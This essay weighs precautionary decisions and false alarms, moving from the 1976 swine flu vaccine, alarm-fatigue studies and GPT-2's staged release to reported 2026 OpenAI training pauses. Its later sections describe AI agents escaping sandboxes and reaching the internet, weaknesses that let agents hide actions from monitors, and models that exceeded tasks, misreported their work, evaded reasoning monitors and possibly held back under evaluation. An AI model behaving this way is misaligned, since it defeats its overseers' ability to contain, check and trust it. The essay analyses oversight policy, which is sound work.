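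The US government's response to swine flu in 1976 shows the danger of deciding too much at once. After an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey killed one soldier, the government decided both to make a vaccine and to offer it to the whole population. More than 40 million people received it, but no epidemic came. Officials stopped the programme in December after some recipients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for not separating the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it.

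Officials had feared that influenza would spread faster than they could vaccinate people. That is a good reason to prepare early, but preparing to vaccinate people doesn't commit anyone to doing it. Similarly, an AI developer can build a filter or a secure testing environment while it is still finding out whether a model needs one.

### Why most alarms can be false

To use the rule, staff need the probability that an alarm is real, which can be far lower than the accuracy of the test suggests. Suppose 1% of cases are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 cases:

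| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| **No alarm** | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms, about 8%, are for dangerous cases. Safe cases are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the dangerous cases do.

A test like this can still be useful. At the costs in the earlier example, another week of tests after every alarm would cost $216 million and prevent $4.5 billion of damage. Shelving all 108 models instead would cost $54 billion and prevent only $9 billion of damage.

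The same reasoning applies to the alert of 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff let its agents continue after they had scanned the company's network. Even if only one such alert in 200 led to a serious incident, stopping the run would have been worthwhile if the incident would do more than 200 times as much harm as the interruption. If most scans are harmless, that would explain why staff let the agents continue, but it wouldn't necessarily justify the decision.

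### A second test

If staff apply a second, independent test of the same accuracy to the 108 flagged cases, it will flag about 8 of the 9 dangerous ones and 10 of the 99 safe ones. About 45% of the cases flagged twice are dangerous. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of danger by nine, because the test is nine times as likely to flag a dangerous case as a safe one. A third alarm would raise the probability of danger to 88%.

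But a developer that acts only after two alarms will miss 19% of the dangerous cases instead of 10%. It can reduce this problem by taking a less disruptive step after the first alarm, such as restricting access, and saving the more disruptive step for the second.

This calculation fails if the two tests' false alarms share a cause. Suppose both tests wrongly flag any model that discusses hacking in detail, and this explains 50 of the 99 false alarms. The second test will flag those 50 again, plus about five of the other 49. Only 13% of the double alarms would be real, compared with 45% if the tests were independent. If the second test repeats all of the first test's false alarms, the probability stays at 8%.

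Reassuring results can also share a cause, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave well or hide an ability in every test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Its scores on some of OpenAI's biology tests fell slightly, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model was holding back, but the tests may also have measured different skills.

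### Do people stop responding?

False alarms can also do harm by making people ignore the next warning. Research on tornadoes gives mixed evidence of this "cry wolf" effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with higher rates of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Trainor and colleagues (2015) also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter or other protective action.

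In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim and colleagues (2019) found instead that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents acted on a tornado warning. Residents didn't know the rate and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Many people hear only a few warnings a year, so they have little chance to learn how often the warnings are wrong.

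Hospital staff get far more practice with alarms. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from the monitors in five intensive care units over 31 days, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when they had heard more unimportant alarms in the previous two hours. Busy shifts may explain part of the delay.

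On-call staff at an AI company are more like the nurses than a household in a tornado zone, because their monitoring can produce alerts every day. Developers should therefore worry more about frequent automatic alerts than about an occasional mistaken warning from a researcher.

Warnings may work better if they state a probability. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had volunteers decide each night, after receiving advice, whether to salt a town's roads. Volunteers who received many false alarms trusted the advice less and followed it less often, but a small reduction in false alarms made little difference. Adding the probability of frost to the advice improved volunteers' decisions. People who know that a warning has a 10% chance of being right have less reason to feel misled when nothing happens.

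### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and said the restriction made it harder for academics to study the model. The restriction also gave limited protection, because in August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates published a replica of the full model, built with about $50,000 of computing.

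GPT-2 has since become a standard example of a false alarm. In March 2025, OpenAI cited the release as a case of outsized caution given the model's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, objected. He agreed that immediate publication would probably have been fine, but said this did not make it responsible given what people knew in 2019.

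Brundage is right about how to judge the decision, because the rule depends on the probability at the time, not the outcome. The delay lasted less than nine months and OpenAI could end it at any time, so even a modest chance of serious misuse justified it. Part of the warning was also early rather than false. In 2022, OpenAI reported stopping hundreds of attempts to misuse GPT-3, the next model. Many were for purposes it had not expected to be so common, such as promoting dubious medical products.

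### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI took much more disruptive precautions in 2026. After the Hugging Face breach in July, it paused some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on products for customers continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into its more secure environments first, so the pause did less harm to the work it was meant to support.

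Part of the cost depended on competitors. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, so a delay could affect more than the revenue from one product.

The new controls detected the next escape quickly but did not prevent it. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got round a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. In July, detection had taken eight days. If the September alert was in OpenAI's most severe class, staff took much longer to stop the run than the company's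 30-minute rule allows.

OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This second pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

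These findings are good evidence that the second pause was worthwhile, because staff repaired real escape routes before training resumed. Outsiders benefited too, since one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and its developers have since released a corrected version. But a determined search will find faults in almost any large system, so the findings don't show that another escape was imminent. OpenAI could have done some of this testing without a pause, though its models might then have used a flaw before staff found it.

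The pause also did not prove that the repaired systems were safe. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but neither METR nor Redwood Research had verified this.

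### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This problem was separate from the 20 September escape, which involved an agent running on a different model. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking, and did not always report accurately what it had done. It also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify these evaluations.

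The model had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it can also lead the agent to work around a restriction. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there is a trade-off "for anything regarding safety and alignment" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The shelved model was due in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have offered similar savings, customers paid considerably more during those weeks than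 they would have without the delay.

OpenAI may also have lost business to Anthropic, but the amount is hard to estimate. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing until 2027, but doesn't say that the shelved model was the reason. The company still lost far less than it would have by abandoning a model permanently, so it needed less evidence to justify the decision.

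The safety benefit is uncertain. According to the OpenAI findings that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved partly because of inaccurate reporting, but these results don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra.

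### When a warning prevents the harm

If OpenAI had stopped its hacking tests on 27 June and secured them properly, Hugging Face would have been safe. But many people at OpenAI might have remembered the pause as an expensive reaction to a routine scan.

Prevented harms make the record of past warnings misleading. If a company receives 20 warnings, five of them real, and its staff prevent the harm in four of those five cases, outsiders see one harm and 19 apparent false alarms. The false-alarm rate looks like 95%, but it is actually 75%. The apparent rate rises as staff get better at preventing harm, so managers who rely on this record will respond to fewer warnings.

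Comparing those who acted on a warning with those who didn't can help show whether the precautions were needed. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on repairing software that stored years as two digits. Very little went wrong, even in several countries that had done much less, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary. But those countries may have depended less on computers, and they benefited from repairs made by international software suppliers.

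AI developers can often run a better comparison because they can keep a copy of the model from before it was repaired. Staff can test the copy in a sealed environment with imitation targets to see whether it does what the warning predicted. If it does so in 30 of 100 runs and the repaired model does so in none, the warning was correct about the model even though nobody was hurt. This works less well for misuse, since no test can show whether a criminal would have wanted to use the ability.

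Anyone who issues a warning or a precautionary rating should state in advance what result would count against it. Otherwise, they can claim that the absence of a disaster proves their warning worked.

### How much evidence should come first?

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI develops faster than evidence about its risks appears. Governments that act early may commit to measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

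*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that governments should base AI policy on evidence and use policy to produce more of it. It recommends encouraging developers to test models before release and publish more information, monitoring harms after release, and protecting independent researchers who look for faults. Experience supports the case for evidence. Experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, and a rule based on their forecasts would have relied on that error.

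A few months earlier, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of proof can make governments neglect real risks. AI companies control much of the evidence about their own models, and some harms are easier to measure than others. The paper compares calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation by insisting that the science was unsettled. The comparison shows how companies can misuse such calls, though others may make them without wanting to delay regulation.

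Casper and colleagues also want governments to begin with measures that produce evidence, such as requiring developers to document and report risks, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Under the decision rule, even a small probability of harm justifies these measures, because their burden is small compared with the harm they might prevent.

The disagreement is harder to resolve when the measures are expensive and the harm has never happened. If stopping a project costs $500 million and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion, the rule is to stop at any probability above 0.05%. Nobody can reliably distinguish 0.05% from 0.005% for an event without precedent. If the rule were applied mechanically, anyone could block a project by imagining a large enough disaster. The rule also leaves out the good the project might do, unless the cost of stopping includes lost benefits such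 as new medicines.

Demanding proof of harm is no better, because some harms may not happen on a smaller scale first, where people could learn from them. A more workable standard would require a specific route to the harm and some sign that a model can complete the hardest step. Developers and governments can then start with reversible measures and set a date to review them. Better evidence may arrive within weeks for cyber-attacks but may never arrive for biological weapons, so decisions about biological weapons will depend more on how much harm people are willing to risk.
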